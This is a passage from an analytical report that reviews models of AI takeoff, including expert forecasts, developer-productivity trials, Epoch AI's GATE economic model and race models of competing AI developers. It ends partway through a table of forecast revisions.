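The question is precise, but nobody could answer it by measurement alone, because no single benchmark can fairly compare models of such different ability. The study therefore defines the answer as the judgment of an imagined panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. The participants' written reasons suggest that some still understood the question differently.

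Participants also gave probabilities conditional on particular test results. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Nearly all the change was among the superforecasters, and it narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed their estimates little, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

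These conditional answers are arguably more useful than the headline probabilities, because they identify a measurement that could settle a disagreement. METR treats them as only suggestive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative and participants differed by orders of magnitude on several questions. The two groups also still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect society. When the questions set no condition, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the experts' median was above 18% for each.

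### Separate values from three modellers

Each modeller at the AI Futures Project supplies a full set of parameters. The project doesn't average them, and readers can run the model with any set. For the research taste slope, which strongly affects the speed of takeoff, Kokotajlo uses 3, Halstead 2.69 and Lifland 2.3. Lifland raised his value from 2.1 after learning of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published, and the same work influenced Halstead. The three values are therefore probably closer together than independent estimates would be.

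Separate sets of values let a reader trace each forecast only partly to the beliefs behind it, because the modellers also adjust the output. With Lifland's original values, the median run took about five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence, but his own median estimate was two years. In August 2026, Halstead applied a randomly chosen maximum takeoff length to each run (two, five or ten years, or none) and a six-month minimum to a quarter of runs. He wanted to allow for automated hardware research and bottlenecks that the model omits. These limits are also judgements, and they can affect the results as much as the model's official parameters.

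One parameter in the AI Futures Model is how fast research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra compute for experiments. The modellers' 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 201 times the normal speed. Automating all coding would only double the pace of research at the low end, but would fit about two hundred years of work into one year at the high end.

The width of this interval fairly reflects the experts' uncertainty. Elicitation can produce a documented range like this one, with reasons that other people can examine and replace. The range also shows which guess a forecast depends on. It is not evidence about what happens when a company has unlimited coding labour, because none of the experts has seen such a company. Asking a hundred more experts would cancel out some individual errors, but not an error they all share because they reason from the same few human laboratories.

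### Self-reported and measured uplift

Surveys about present uplift ought to be more reliable because respondents are describing their own work, but they still have to imagine how that work would have gone without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such beliefs in a randomized trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

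METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most, and METR considers its estimates of the speed-up unreliable and probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speed-up at 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

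In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard ten times as fast, but the dashboard might add little to the project.

The table converts the trials' results into uplift, so a value below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

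| Source | Period | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' belief afterwards | Early 2025 | 1.25 |
| First trial, measured | Early 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR's survey, value as recalled | March 2025 | 1.3 |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
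| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Early 2026 | 4 |

The survey respondents' recollection of March 2025 is close to what the developers in the first trial believed and well above what the researchers measured. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their recollection could be correct, or it could contain the same error. The developers in the trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If that error still applied in 2026, the survey's 1.4 to 2 would become roughly 0.9 to 1.3, and Anthropic's 4 would become 2.7. Nobody knows whether it still applies, since the tools have improved and people have more experience with them.

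METR has other reasons to suspect that the survey answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

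Anthropic's figures are difficult to compare even with one another. According to the AI Futures Project, the earlier figure, 1.25, was the median for a group selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later figure, 4, was a geometric mean. METR reports that Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents and the later one had 130. These differences could account for some of the apparent growth. They could also hide some growth, because the heavy users in the earlier group probably gained more from AI than their colleagues did.

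The figure of 4 also fits poorly with Anthropic's judgement, in the same documentation, that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Overall progress depends on compute as well as labour, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested raising labour uplift to the power 0.55 to allow for this. A 4-fold uplift would then make progress 2.1 times as fast, and a 2.5-fold uplift about 1.7 times as fast.

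In a note for METR, Kwa estimates an uplift of roughly 2.5 without relying on workers' reports of their own productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of their time before AI and other work has not sped up, the formula gives an uplift of 2.8. This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are hard to substitute, people shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce the observed output. The time saved on coding then offsets the lower value of extra code.

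Kwa lowers the estimate because AI probably helps less with high-stakes code and may write longer code for the same purpose. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines, a rough figure from the first trial, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Task speedups estimated from records of individual work can overstate the uplift from AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time.

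METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers as well as workers. It also wants to survey the same people again. Its respondents predicted an uplift of 2.5 for March 2027, so a repeat survey could compare that prediction with what they report then. Agreement would show only that their answers were consistent. A randomized trial would be a stronger check, but trials become harder to run as fewer people are willing to work without AI. Comparing newer models with older ones, the approach discussed earlier and based on a request by Cunningham and colleagues, could avoid this problem.

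## Fitting investment and growth to past compute and revenue

Surveys and trials of uplift concern the research loop. The economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more AI, is better documented publicly because companies report their revenue and data centre spending. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates this loop for the world economy. Public records can be used to set the model's starting point, but its results depend mainly on quantities that aren't in any records.

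### From investment to output

The first of GATE's three modules converts spending into effective compute. Each year, spending can go toward chips or toward research that improves chips or software. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware benefits only new purchases. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more because suppliers can't build factories quickly.

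The second module converts effective compute into automation. Below a threshold, AI does only the small share of tasks it does today. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of the rest until AI can do every task. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of those tasks. "Digital workers" run on the compute not used for training and replace people on automated tasks.

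The third module combines human and digital workers with capital. With the default settings in *GATE*, world output is

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is general productivity, which stays constant. T combines all labour tasks. The parameter ρ determines how easily one task can replace another. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so tasks are complements.

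Part of each year's output pays for the next year's investment. While people do most of the work, there are eventually too few workers for the extra machines, which slows growth. Once AI can do every task, the economy can build labour as well as capital. Doubling both then doubles output, so the shortage of workers no longer slows growth.

### Why the planner invests so much

GATE's planner maximizes the value of consumption over time and knows in advance how much compute each task needs. By default, the planner discounts the future by 5% a year. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to a person's consumption raised to the power −η. With the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

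A rough calculation shows why this planner favours huge investments. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's labour compensation at about $50 trillion a year. If AI that can do all this work is ten years away, and extra spending now could bring it forward by one year, the extra $50 trillion is worth about $30 trillion today after discounting, or $11 trillion if people will by then consume twice as much. The planner would therefore pay trillions of dollars to gain that year.

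### The default run

According to Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE*, the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho gave the figures for 2025 as 24% and $25 trillion. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. In their default run, growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30%, which they define as explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%.

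In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the probability of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that output would have to rise at that rate on average across all sectors, including mining ore by hand and low-skilled cleaning.

Epoch AI offers three optional additions that slow growth in the model. In one, the planner underestimates the effect of research spending and never corrects the error, which is a factor of ten in Potlogea and Ho's run. In another, the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three active, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

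Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is more robust than they had expected. However, all these runs keep its cause, which is that AI eventually becomes able to do every task, even in the run where the planner doubts that it will. The launch post acknowledges that AI would often need robots or other equipment to replace people, a requirement that GATE leaves out. The additions therefore mostly test how fast the economy approaches full automation, rather than whether it gets there.

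Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would force the model towards a desired result. That is a risk, but leaving out a known bottleneck also affects the result.

Epoch AI trusts GATE's general dynamics more than its numbers. But those dynamics depend on the assumption that only compute and better algorithms improve AI. Potlogea and Ho also call their conclusions qualitative. But their conclusion that the world may be investing far too little in AI is hard to separate from the $25 trillion figure.

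### Planned and actual investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The planner's figure for 2025, $25 trillion, is about 60 times what they spent that year. Other companies also invest in AI, and some of the four companies' spending is unrelated to AI, but neither correction could close the gap. Even if the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would not reach $25 trillion until 2033.

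Potlogea and Ho aren't certain why the gap is so large. Investors may expect regulation or special taxes, or they may see obstacles that GATE omits. AI companies also capture only part of the benefit of their research, but making the planner undervalue research hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about full automation lowers that investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still about 40 times the four companies' spending.

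They take the gap as some evidence that the world should invest more. That follows only if GATE is roughly right about the returns to investment, and the gap is a reason to doubt that it is. Because the planner chooses what would be best, a modeller can always blame a mismatch on real investors rather than on the model.

As a forecast, the default run is already wrong about investment in its first year. The error carries forward because growth in 2027 depends on chips that the planner buys in 2025 but that nobody bought in reality. A modeller could instead feed actual and announced spending into the other two modules, much as Kwa uses fixed schedules for compute and staff. This would correct the starting path, but the model would no longer explain how investment responds to better AI.

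### The reviewers' objections

Epoch AI published a review by Ryan Greenblatt, who had spent about three hours on the GATE paper. He thought GATE made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in takeoff. He could not see how it handled diminishing returns as software research nears its limits, AI that gets better at research as training compute grows, or AI that speeds up building chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

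The published equations do account for his first objection. With a 10,000-fold limit on software efficiency, for example, a 100-fold rise halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces, on top of the usual diminishing returns. His other two objections still apply. GATE measures research in dollars, so a research budget buys no more progress when AI becomes a far better researcher. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce an explosion driven by software alone, because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

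The economist Ben Golub was more favourable. In his review for Epoch AI, he recommended publication and praised the separate treatment of hardware and software. He mainly criticised the constant ρ. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, which would change how human and AI labour combine. He thought many of the qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy.

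Golub also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change investment. Companies racing for a monopoly might invest too much, and they do not bear all the harm from dangers such as losing control of weapons. The optional research adjustment partly covers this, since it changes the value the planner assigns to research. The paper also acknowledges that it omits changes in ρ and new kinds of work.

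Benzell and Fradkin object that GATE needs the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, even though washing and cutting hair are complements and a podcast and its transcript are closer to substitutes. Fradkin adds that automating their own podcast's transcripts did little for productivity, because without automation they would probably have had none. He concedes that macroeconomists use a single elasticity all the time.

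Critics attack GATE both for being too aggressive and for being too conservative. Potlogea and Ho see this as a reason for moderate confidence, but the criticisms concern different parts of the model and need not cancel out. If Greenblatt is right about research and Benzell and Fradkin are right about production, AI will improve faster than in GATE but add less to output.

### What past data determine

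Records give fairly good starting values for much of GATE, including world output of about $110 trillion, a labour force of 3.6 billion and chip prices. Past growth in compute, spending and revenue also gives their growth rates for the next year or two. This data may be nearly enough for a short projection in which little changes.

The starting share of automated tasks is calculated rather than measured. Benzell could not tell where the figure of 10% came from, but according to a footnote in the *GATE* paper, the modellers fix the other parameters, including ρ, and then solve for the share that reproduces today's spending on compute. A different ρ gives a different share and matches that spending equally well.

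For example, suppose AI earns 1% of all spending on labour tasks, and does ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one. By direct calculation from the third module, AI does 1.6% of tasks if ρ is −0.2, 4.3% if ρ is −0.65, and 50% if ρ is −2. GATE lets users choose any of these values of ρ. When tasks are poor substitutes, an abundant task becomes very cheap, so a small share of spending can cover a large share of tasks.

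The choice of ρ matters more as automation advances. The table, also calculated from the third module, shows the largest factor by which unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could multiply world output, compared with an economy without AI. The calculation holds capital fixed and lets workers move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −5 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −0.2 |
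|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 6 | 45 | 7,900 |

The highest figure is less than one and a half times the lowest at 10% automation, but more than 1,000 times the lowest at 90%. Ordinary changes in the economy could hide much of the difference at 10%. Revenue does not solve this problem, because it measures what customers pay for tasks that AI can already do. We also cannot tell from past compute and spending how much research will yield once AI does all of it.

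A slope estimated from past data depends on which data the modeller includes. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, an unreviewed preprint, relates AI models' benchmark scores to their training compute. Scores rise in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.064 across 131 models from 2020 to 2025, but to the power 0.159 across 56 recent large models. Doubling the score would therefore take about 50,000 times as much compute on the first estimate and 78 times as much on the second.

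These results are weak evidence about AI. Compute explains only 5% of the variation in the first sample and 14% in the second. The average score in the first sample is 0.52 out of a maximum of 1, so it could not double. The preprint still shows how much a parameter can change when the modeller chooses different data from the same period.

### Several loops in one matrix

GATE holds productivity outside AI constant, partly because automating research across the economy could make consumption grow without limit, which the model's planner could not easily handle. Davidson and colleagues include that possibility in their April 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, progress in one research sector helps others and higher output pays for more research, and either effect can offset diminishing returns.

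The effects go into a matrix of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when technology in the same or another sector improves by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. When the matrix scales a mix of improvements up or down without changing their proportions, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue.

A hypothetical example with two sectors shows how this works:

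| Effect on the speed of progress | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chips | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Speed here means the absolute rate of improvement, so a sector's growth rate rises only if its speed increases by a larger percentage than its technology. Neither sector's growth rate can rise through its own progress alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are below 1. Suppose software improves by 1% and chips by 0.72%. Software progress speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.72, or 1.016%, and chip progress by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.72, or 0.732%. Both figures are about 1.6% larger than the improvements that caused them. The largest eigenvalue is therefore about 1.016, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

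Cunningham and colleagues give a shortcut for checking whether growth accelerates when two sectors would each fade alone. It subtracts each sector's effect on itself from 1 and multiplies the two results, which here gives 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. Growth accelerates if the product of the two effects between the sectors is larger. Here that product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so growth accelerates.

If each sector's effect on the other were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the product of these effects would be 0.04 and growth would fade. The economic loop could prevent this if better software also earned enough money to finance extra research, raising software's effect on itself from 0.8 to 0.9. The gaps would then also multiply to 0.04, putting growth exactly at the threshold. A financial effect far too weak to sustain acceleration by itself could therefore determine whether growth fades.

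The result is fragile. In the original example, lowering software's effect on itself from 0.8 to 0.77 makes growth fade, and none of the estimates of research returns discussed earlier is that precise. Cunningham and his co-authors add that the condition holds only while the elasticities keep their present values. If progress in one sector stops helping the other, one may accelerate alone.

Davidson and his co-authors calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity in their model if task automation advances fast enough. But past trends cannot show how fast AI will automate tasks it has never done.

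### Pindyck's objection to climate-economy models

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model. The term is best known from climate economics, where such models link emissions, warming and economic damage. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Robert Pindyck (2013) argued that we can learn very little from these climate models. He wrote that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate almost arbitrarily, although these inputs strongly affect the recommended policy. In his view, the equations for damage at high temperatures have no basis in theory or data, and the models are useless for assessing catastrophe. He concluded that their numerical results create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

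Much of this applies to GATE. Its users can set η to anywhere from 1 to 6, which determines how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. In the earlier calculation, bringing full automation forward by a year was worth $11 trillion. That figure rises to $15 trillion if η is 1 and falls to about $0.5 trillion if η is 6, so a judgement about the value of future wealth can greatly change how much the planner invests, even if the technology stays the same.

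Nobody has observed the upper part of GATE's automation curve, a weakness it shares with the climate models' damage equations. GATE also leaves out catastrophes, including the loss of control that Golub mentions. Unlike climate modellers, GATE's users don't have to wait decades for a first check, because they can compare its investment path with company spending every year.

John Weyant (2017) argued in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* that the climate models are useful for exploring the consequences of different policies and assumptions, even if nobody should trust their exact numbers. This defence also fits Epoch AI's own description of GATE. A user can learn from GATE, for example, that doubt about full automation reduces the planner's investment far more than underestimating research does.

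The defence is weaker for GATE results that depend on the automation curve, which links effective compute to the share of all human work that AI can do. Scientists have tested the link between carbon dioxide and temperature in climate models against independent physical evidence, but nobody has comparable evidence for the automation curve.

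## Agent-based models of competing developers and states

GATE has one planner for the whole world, so nobody in it has to guess what a competitor will do. Real developers and governments make such guesses, which affect how much they spend and how careful they are. A model with separate actors can include this behaviour, but the modeller has to decide how strongly each actor reacts, what it knows about the others and how dangerous it thinks AI is.

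### What rivals change

When two developers compete, each one's spending may depend on the other's. Suppose each would raise its spending by 50% a year if its rival's spending stayed level, and adds half of the rival's growth rate to that 50% if it doesn't. Both settle at 100% growth a year, because 50 plus half of 100 is 100. If they add four fifths of the rival's growth rate instead, both settle at 250%.

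Spending records alone do not show how strong this reaction is. Two developers that ignore each other and grow by 100% a year leave the same record as two that each grow by 50% plus half of the other's growth. The difference appears only when something affects one of them separately, such as a regulator freezing its spending. A rival that was ignoring it then keeps growing by 100%, while a rival that was reacting to it slows to 50%.

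Secrecy can raise spending too. If each developer in the example overestimates the other's growth by 20 percentage points, they settle at 120% instead of 100%. Imitation tends to shrink a lead, since a follower who can copy the leader's methods does not have to discover them. Governments can limit or subsidise spending directly, or change what developers expect of one another.

The number of competitors can also change the result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and find a critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer competitors than this, but when there are more, they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers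 the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A single feedback equation cannot produce this result because it has no variable for the number of firms.

### A race model in full

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents one of the best-documented race models. Two developers race to win a prize B, which takes W rounds of work. In each round they also share market income b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at speed s > 1. In each round, others discover this with probability q, and the unsafe developer then earns nothing for that round. A developer that is unsafe throughout also loses all its gains to a disaster with probability p.

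The table uses values from one of the paper's cases (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, q = 0.5, p = 0.6, W = 100 and B = 10,000). The payoffs follow from the paper's formulas.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Market payoff in one round | Average per round, with prize and disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1−q)·b/(s+1) + q·b − c = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1−q)·s·b/(s+1) = 1.2 | (1−p)·(s·B/W + 1.2) = 60.5 |
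| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1−q²)·b/2 = 1.5 | (1−p)·(s·B/(2W) + 1.5) = 30.6 |

Each developer gets 51 if both are safe and 30.6 if both are unsafe. But each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, getting 60.5 instead of 51 against a safe rival and 30.6 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. Han and colleagues include a third strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. It does no better against an unsafe rival, because by the second round the rival is ahead and will win the prize.

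The developers do not calculate any of this. The model has a population of 100 players who race in pairs and sometimes copy one another. A player with average payoff f₁ copies one with average payoff f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θ(f₂ − f₁)))

where θ is how strongly payoffs influence copying (the paper calls it β). Suppose half the players are always safe and half always unsafe. Their average payoffs are then 26.2 and 45.7. With θ at 0.1, a safe player who compares itself with an unsafe one switches with a probability of 88%, while the reverse switch has a probability of 12%. Unsafe development therefore spreads, although it leaves everyone worse off.

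When the prize is much larger than market income, two thresholds summarise the model. Players do better if all are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

and safe behaviour tends to spread when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though all players would prefer a safe race, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 0.33, they argue, enforcing safety would do harm by slowing innovation.

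### Which results survive a change of assumptions

In a short race, Han and colleagues still find the three zones when they vary θ from 0.001 to 0.1, and when they assume that a disaster also harms the safe rival. Adding competitors leaves the lower threshold unchanged but raises the upper one, to 0.94 with five teams. This widens the range in which unsafe development spreads against the players' own interests.

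The length of the race matters far more. If winning takes a million rounds, market income outweighs the prize, and the speed advantage no longer affects whether players do better by acting safely or unsafely. Safe behaviour can then spread even where players would earn more by taking risks, so the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking in part of the range. A policymaker who does not know how long the race will last could regulate in the wrong direction.

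The paper does not vary its assumption about how to count the prize. Payoffs are averages per round, and unsafe developers finish in fewer rounds, so reaching the prize 1.5 times as fast makes it worth 1.5 times as much. If the prize counted only once, however early it came, the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to zero and the upper one from 0.78 to 0.67. The zone in which everyone benefits from unsafe development would disappear. "Everyone" here means only the developers, since the model's measure of social welfare is their average payoff and leaves out harm to the public.

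In most of these variations, competition can still spread unsafe development when the risk is moderate. But the advice against regulating low-risk races holds only if speed is very valuable and the public bears little of the risk.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game for money. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player with more progress won the prize but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

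The researchers had preregistered two hypotheses: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The table compares the average behaviour of the 338 people in the main analysis with the predictions of an evolutionary version of the model in which payoffs strongly influence copying. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

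| Maximum risk of setback | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The prediction changes abruptly between 60% and 90% risk, where people's behaviour did not change. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by lowering θ from 2 to 0.01 and making players switch strategy at random more often. But when θ is 0.01, a strategy that earns 20 points more than another is copied only 55% of the time. If the model's four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe at every level of risk. A model close to that even mix needs only small adjustments to reach 56% or 64% unsafe moves, so the good fit is weak evidence that the model describes how people decide.

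One prediction got a fairer test. After seeing the first results, the researchers revised the model. The revised version implied a clearer difference at lower risk, so they recruited the 10% group to check. That group did play unsafe more often. However, about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in play was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

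The strongest pattern was reciprocity. A participant's odds of playing unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival's unsafe move. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play only after a round in which both players had played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Both findings come from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

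The model also assumes that only the winner can suffer a setback, so at 90% the best strategy is to stay slightly behind an unsafe rival. In reality, a developer in second place can have accidents too.

### Language models playing the race

Some researchers now use language models as the actors, which saves them from writing a rule for each decision. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same two-player game. A program showed both players the state of the race, collected their moves before revealing either, and calculated the results. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model and 340 from people.

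| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A simulation of AI competition could therefore produce a cautious industry or a reckless one, depending on which model plays the developers. Players with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but a rival's last move has little influence on its choices, whereas that move was the best predictor of what people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

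Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, so the modeller's choice of description determines much of the result.

They also ran 180 races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, which does not match the steady increase one might expect from Han's model. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

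It is also uncertain how well the players understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this check for the seven models in the table, some of which are far more capable. Without those results, a sensible-looking move does not prove that a model has followed the race.

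### Competing economies

Simulations of states tend to describe them in less detail. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better technology leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. Diffusion of technology to the follower narrows the leader's advantage.

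Sytsma ran the model with thousands of parameter combinations drawn from wide ranges. Two outcomes recurred. Either the follower caught up, or a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Reinvested income or experience from use could be enough to produce the second outcome, even if AI did not improve itself.

The model's form limits what we can learn from the recurrence of these outcomes. Sytsma lists linear dynamics and constant parameters among the model's assumptions, and equations of that kind almost always make a gap either shrink or keep growing. The sweep therefore could not have produced, for example, a lead that grows for ten years and then fades as the follower changes its policy. The finding that the follower gains most by acting early also results largely from the way gaps grow in the model.

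The comparison between causes of dominance is more informative. The follower could often delay or prevent a lead built on reinvestment or experience, but could do little about one driven by self-improving AI once it was under way. This result still depends on the assumptions that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour and that both economies can control it.

The two economies also save at fixed rates, so neither spends more out of fear of the other. Another RAND model centers on how states decide whether to accelerate AGI development. They weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. These beliefs are inputs to the model, so two analysts who assign different beliefs to the same government can get different simulated races.

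### Observed and assumed inputs

The race games use almost no data from the AI industry. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race were not easily available.

| Study | Chosen by the researchers | Observed | Output compared with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Prize, speed advantage, risks, copying rule | Nothing | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Payoffs, levels of risk, possible strategies | Choices of people in the game | Yes, with those choices |
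| Pham and colleagues | Payoffs, levels of risk, prompts | Choices of language models in the game | Yes, with people's choices in the game |

None of the three uses company spending, release dates or shares of computing power. Few models of AI competition appear to have been tested against data, and the tests in the table concern volunteers and language models, not the companies or governments being modelled. Among other recent work, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play users, developers and regulators, leaves testing its predictions to future research. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how competing states might influence one another but leaves turning the map into a numerical simulation as a next step.

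Public records could supply some of the missing inputs. Spending and estimates of computing power would give each developer's starting position, and release dates would show how closely one launch follows another. These records would be less useful for measuring how developers react to each other, because developers also respond to the same chip prices and investors. An event that delays only one developer, such as a failed data centre project, would be a better test. If that developer's rivals then slowed down, that would be evidence that they had been reacting to it. Beliefs about risk are harder to infer, since a company that takes few precautions may think the danger is small, or may think it is large and expect a competitor to go ahead anyway.

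## Comparing the models with what has happened since

Researchers have rarely compared race models with real events, but most of the trajectory models give dates and growth rates that anyone can check. Events so far can test a model's near-term assumptions, such as how fast compute, revenue and benchmark scores grow. They can also test its prediction of when the research loop becomes noticeable, since each model implies how much AI should have sped up research by a given date. They cannot yet test its predictions about what happens once AI does most of the research.

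### How the forecast dates have moved

None of the median dates for full automation has arrived, so the record consists mainly of revisions. As described earlier, the Full Takeoff Model's date moved from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which shows that its near-term assumptions were too cautious. The revised date is not a successful prediction, because it was calculated using the new data. Neither run tests the model's equations for automated research.

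In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*. The modellers said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. They attributed only 0.6 years of the largest shift, which was five years, to time horizons growing more slowly than they had assumed. In April 2026, they moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier because of rapid progress in coding agents.

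The modellers' overall forecasts, which include personal adjustments to the model's output, have moved even more. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median dates for AGI from two of the modellers, although their definitions of AGI varied in the early years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
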